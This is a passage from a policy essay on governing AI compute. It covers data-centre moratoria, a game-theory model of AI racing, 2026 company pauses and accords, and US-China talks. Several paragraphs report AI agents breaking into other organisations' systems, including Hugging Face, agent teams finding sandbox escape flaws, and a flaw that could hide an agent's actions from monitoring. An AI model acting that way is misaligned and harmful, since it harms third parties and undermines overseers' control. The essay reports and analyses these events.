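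The lessons from fisheries may also apply poorly to computing power. Villagers who fished the same waters had to cooperate partly because it was hard to keep anyone out, whereas the owner of a supercomputer can exclude a user by cancelling a password. Garrido-Merchán recognises this, and considers compute the layer where a commons is hardest to sustain, because the properties that make it easy to govern also make it easy for owners to keep others out. He thinks the commons that last will cover several layers. For instance, a cooperative that holds valuable data has something to offer whoever owns the chips.

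### Moving the building

The most common objection to local and state limits is that developers will build somewhere else. They often can, since a model doesn't have to be trained near its users. That isn't a problem for a town that objects to noise or higher electricity bills, because it wants the data centre to go elsewhere, but it's a serious problem for someone who wants less AI or a different kind.

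Developers can avoid local limits by building elsewhere, but this becomes harder as more places adopt them. Reason counted 15 states considering bans in July. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* carries a September headline about a vote by the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, to pause new applications. Loudoun has the world's largest cluster of data centres. If Texas, Virginia and Ohio all became difficult, developers would have fewer places with enough power and land, and would pay more for them. A national moratorium would push them abroad instead. The US government could then restrict exports of the chips, a power that no town and hardly any other country has.

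### Choosing sites without choosing purposes

Local vetoes also do almost nothing to determine what the computers are used for. Texas asked developers for five kinds of information, but not for the purpose of the computing. Its grid pause covered cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud storage as well as AI. A town that approves a data centre for hospital records may later find that the owner has rented it to a company training military agents.

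New York's exception for hospitals and research centres is a rare attempt to distinguish between users. The state's order also tells an agency to help towns negotiate with developers for benefits such as childcare or infrastructure funds. The magazine Reason dismisses the funds as money for politicians' pet projects. A town with the power to refuse a project could instead negotiate for computing time or a public list of the largest customers. The town would have trouble enforcing a ban on particular uses, because the owner can change the software without any change visible from outside.

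isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026), a publisher's proposal for reforming American technology, says that moratoria won't solve the underlying problem, which it takes to be companies' uncontrolled collection of data. It would separate those who hold data from those who compute on it. A company would need a "computational warrant" from the data's holder for each agreed use, and cryptography would let it run the computation without getting a copy. A hospital could then allow a study of cancer and refuse an advertising model. This would give people authority over purpose, which no vote on a building can do, but only where a developer needs data that it doesn't already have. The cryptography can also multiply the computation required.

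### Limiting the state's power

A government that can decide who gets compute can deny it to critics, or to competitors of a favoured company. The 2026 cases give some reason to worry. The Texas governor imposed the state's pause by letter, and his office ended the halt on environmental permits by notice before the public had seen the audit. Nobody has shown that SpaceX received special treatment, but outsiders couldn't check its permit against findings that ERCOT hadn't published. Hochul used an executive order although the legislature had just passed a bill on the same subject.

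Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

- Leave small-scale computing, and computing that isn't for AI, out of the controls.
- Protect privacy, for example by developing ways to check how much a customer computes without seeing the data.
- Use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.
- Review regularly which technologies the controls cover.
- Attach limits on what officials may do and how they must decide.

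The first and fourth safeguards can conflict, because a regulator who keeps lowering the limit as methods improve will eventually reach the small users the first is meant to protect. The last safeguard is the easiest to start with. A state could require officials to publish an audit before acting on it, give written reasons for each refusal, and let developers and neighbours appeal to a court. It could also make every pause expire after a few months unless the legislature voted to extend it. Under that rule, Texas would have had to debate its pause in public, and the governor couldn't have extended it alone.

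## Whether competition forces everyone onto the same path

A state that pauses data centres may lose business to its neighbours. A country that pauses them may lose much more to a rival, and many people who would like a different kind of AI think it is out of reach for this reason. Their argument has four premises:

1. The most capable AI gives whoever has it a large advantage.
2. Every alternative is slower or less capable.
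3. Whoever chooses an alternative therefore loses.
4. No agreement can hold rivals back, so nobody can afford to choose an alternative.

This argument for inevitability is better than most because it can hold even if nobody likes the present path. But it depends on all four premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### How large is the advantage?

President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, which stands for super intelligence (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a reason the same day, saying that attackers were using Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

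Cybersecurity is probably the best example of such an advantage, but even there a lead gives limited protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix and work out the flaw. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's cyber tests, but it turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The American lead did not prevent this, though a better model might help defenders find flaws earlier, and faster updates would also help.

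The word "wins" also implies that the contest has an end. A lead of a few months decides the contest only if it lasts or grows. It might last if customers and engineers become locked in to the leader's products, and it might grow if the leader uses its AI to build better AI.

### How far behind are the alternatives?

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so open models are staying close behind without closing the gap. The lag was longer, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

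A lag in months can understate how far open models trail the best closed model, because it compares an open model with the closed model it has just matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index. GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, had the same score, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

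The four-month figure is also a poor measure of public AI, because companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek built nearly all the leading open-weight models. Epoch credits one of them, GLM-4.6, jointly to Z.ai and Tsinghua University. According to the engineer who used it, Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

Computing power explains little of that difference. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is slightly less than the main Apertus run, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150 and slightly above Grok 4, which took roughly 86 times as much computation. These estimates are rough and leave out experiments and failed runs. Even so, a public laboratory with Moonshot's data, methods and staff could probably match Grok 4 for far less than the nearly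 $1 billion it would cost to repeat Grok 4's training. Such staff and methods may be harder to get than the chips.

The premise that alternatives are less capable therefore holds for general public models so far, but not for every alternative. AlphaFold, for instance, was far ahead of its rivals at predicting protein structures. A follower's lag could also grow if the leaders stopped selling their best models, as Leicht argues in opposing the fast-follower strategy.

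### When second best is good enough

Many tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds little. According to RedMonk (2026), a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 15 per cent on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, in July 2023, and a Granite model of nearly the same size scored 93 per cent in May 2026. Someone who needs such arithmetic gains almost nothing from a frontier model. Translating a form or finding the right page on a government website is similar. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's own chips matched the frontier within a year.

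In a contest, however, success depends on being better than the opponent, as when a bank defends itself against hackers or a trading firm tries to be right before other firms.

Long jobs are a third case, because small differences in reliability add up. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent. On a single step hardly anyone would notice. Over 100 steps, their chances of finishing without an error are

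0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent and 0.98^100 ≈ 13 per cent.

Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the real difference may be smaller. But it helps explain why companies pay for the best coding agents and adds to the commercial pull towards agents. The premium for the best agents may not last. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

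A country can sometimes choose an alternative without giving up frontier AI. Switzerland built Apertus, and Swiss companies can still buy Claude. A public model, a Māori speech recogniser or a shared computer adds to what a country already has, and the country gives up only the money it spends. The premise that a country loses by choosing an alternative applies mainly to proposals that remove the frontier option, such as a national moratorium, a licence that no general agent can get, or a decision to build only Scientist AI. Even then, the country might grow more slowly without suffering losses comparable to those of a war.

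### Could the gap grow by itself?

A leader that uses AI to do AI research might pull further ahead each year. Suppose two laboratories each take one step of progress a month, and one is four steps behind. If AI doubles the speed of both, the gap stays at four steps, but the follower can now cover that distance in two months instead of four. If only the leader speeds up, perhaps because it keeps its best model for its own researchers, it takes 24 steps in the next year while the follower takes 12, and the gap grows from four steps to 16.

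The companies report that AI already does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

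These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent. The figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. By Amdahl's law, writing code faster helps little if each experiment still takes a week to run on the chips.

A self-sustaining acceleration should appear as a rising rate of improvement. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is only slightly faster. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could not yet produce research that the original authors accepted.

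Amodei nonetheless wrote in September that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". He could be right, since one of the main measures of AI progress is no longer reliable for long tasks. METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, says it has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to give reliable results above that length. So nobody has shown or ruled out a self-sustaining acceleration. This uncertainty encourages racing, because a government that expects runaway progress will highly value even a small lead.

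### When racing is the best reply

The premise that no agreement can hold rivals back is partly about incentives, which a simple game can model. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards the most capable AI or hold back, which might mean slowing down, licensing agents or building only tools. Higher numbers are better, and each cell gives A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
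| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| A races | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6 by both holding back.

This result depends on the numbers, and each row of the next table changes one assumption.

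| Change | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Race (9 against 6) | Race (3 against 1) |
| Racing alone brings 5, not 9 | Hold back (6 against 5) | Race (3 against 1) |
| Falling behind leaves a country with 4, not 1 | Race (9 against 6) | Hold back (4 against 3) |
| Any racing brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each country 20 | Hold back (6 against 5) | Race (−1 against −3) |
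| Each country that races adds such a chance | Hold back (6 against 5) | Hold back (−3 against −5) |
| Each country has a 75 per cent chance of discovering a secret race in time to join it | Hold back (6 against 4.5) | Race (3 against 2.5) |

There would be no reason to race if leading alone were less valuable and coming second were less painful. The evidence on the size of the leader's advantage therefore matters a great deal to whether an agreement could work.

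A shared risk of disaster also gives countries a reason to hold back. If one racer is enough to cause the disaster, holding back alone gives no protection, so each country holds back only if it expects the other to. If a second racer adds to the risk, a country gains by holding back even when its rival doesn't. Both countries have to believe the risk is large, though. A government that put the chance at 5 per cent would subtract only 1 from each result involving a race, and would still race.

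Verification works by making cheating pay less. A country that races secretly gets 9 if nobody notices in time and 3 if its rival finds out and joins in. With a chance q of discovery, it can expect

9 × (1 − q) + 3 × q = 9 − 6q,

which is less than 6 once q is above one half. An imperfect inspection system could therefore be enough. But discovery has to come early enough to matter, and inspectors have an easier job counting chips than working out what thousands of them are computing. Verification also doesn't get anyone started, since a country that is sure its rival will race should still race.

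### What companies promised in 2026

Several companies temporarily paused some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

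OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it blocked internet access and had teams of agents look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, but outsiders couldn't confirm that the danger had passed. In an earlier review, the research groups METR and Redwood had also found vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

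Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's pause began, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Still, the pause lasted 11 days, less than a tenth of the four months by which open-weight models trail. The September pause shows only that a leading company can pause briefly without losing its lead.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed longer-lasting measures, which were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperate globally. No company agreed to limit its pace. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for his company, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

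In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company acted on the race argument even though its chief executive wants to slow AI development.

Next, in the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight of the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. On 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and auditor in place by the end of the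 month and minimum standards by 31 January 2027. CNA quotes the White House as saying that the board committees "will aim to" meet by the same date.

None of this limits how fast anyone builds AI, but it could make a later limit easier to verify, because an auditor already working inside a company is well placed to notice whether a training run has stopped. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a separate government task force created on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February.

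Companies that want to agree on a slower pace may also need the government's permission, since agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell can violate antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the task force, has warned against letting companies cite safety to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

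### What Washington and Beijing promised

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to open a dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the two governments added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and that both confirmed it in their own statements.

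On 10 November Bessent said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, over Beijing's objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

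After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military action. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, but neither government seems to have announced a result.

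Even the warning channel needs a lot of preparation. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably hire technical staff to do it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

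The agreements cover accidents and loss of human control, where both countries expect to suffer, but leave out speed, where each hopes to gain. This is roughly what the game predicts. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". So the pessimists were right about 2026, but they haven't shown that no agreement could work, because neither government has proposed a speed limit backed by inspections. Meanwhile, the US has tried to slow China without an agreement by restricting its access to chips. This gives the US time, but it also gives China another reason to build its own chips, and Bessent says that China has ordered few of those it is still allowed to buy.

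### A technology that most countries have left alone

Countries have held back from an attractive technology before. One example is heritable human genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child was born in 2019, and nobody is publicly known to have produced another since.

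No worldwide treaty requires this restraint. Françoise Baylis and colleagues, in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), found that of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited such pregnancies, five of those with exceptions, and none expressly permitted them. Research on editing continued, including on embryos in some countries, so governments blocked one use of the technology without stopping the science. The restraint may not last. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, had raised $30 million to work on editing embryos.

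The comparison shows that rivals can leave a technology that looks profitable alone for years without a global enforcer. But they had much less reason to race than AI developers do. A country with a few edited children gains no power over its neighbours, and it would wait decades to learn whether the edits had helped. Most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can already test embryos and choose an unaffected one. In the game's terms, a country gains little by racing alone and loses almost nothing by falling behind. Frontier AI, by contrast, already earns tens of billions of dollars a year, and both governments expect it to matter in war.

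Genome editing also has a clear line between research and use, because an edited embryo in a dish harms nobody until a doctor uses it to start a pregnancy. Training a model, by contrast, produces the finished system, which can do damage before anyone decides to release it, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.
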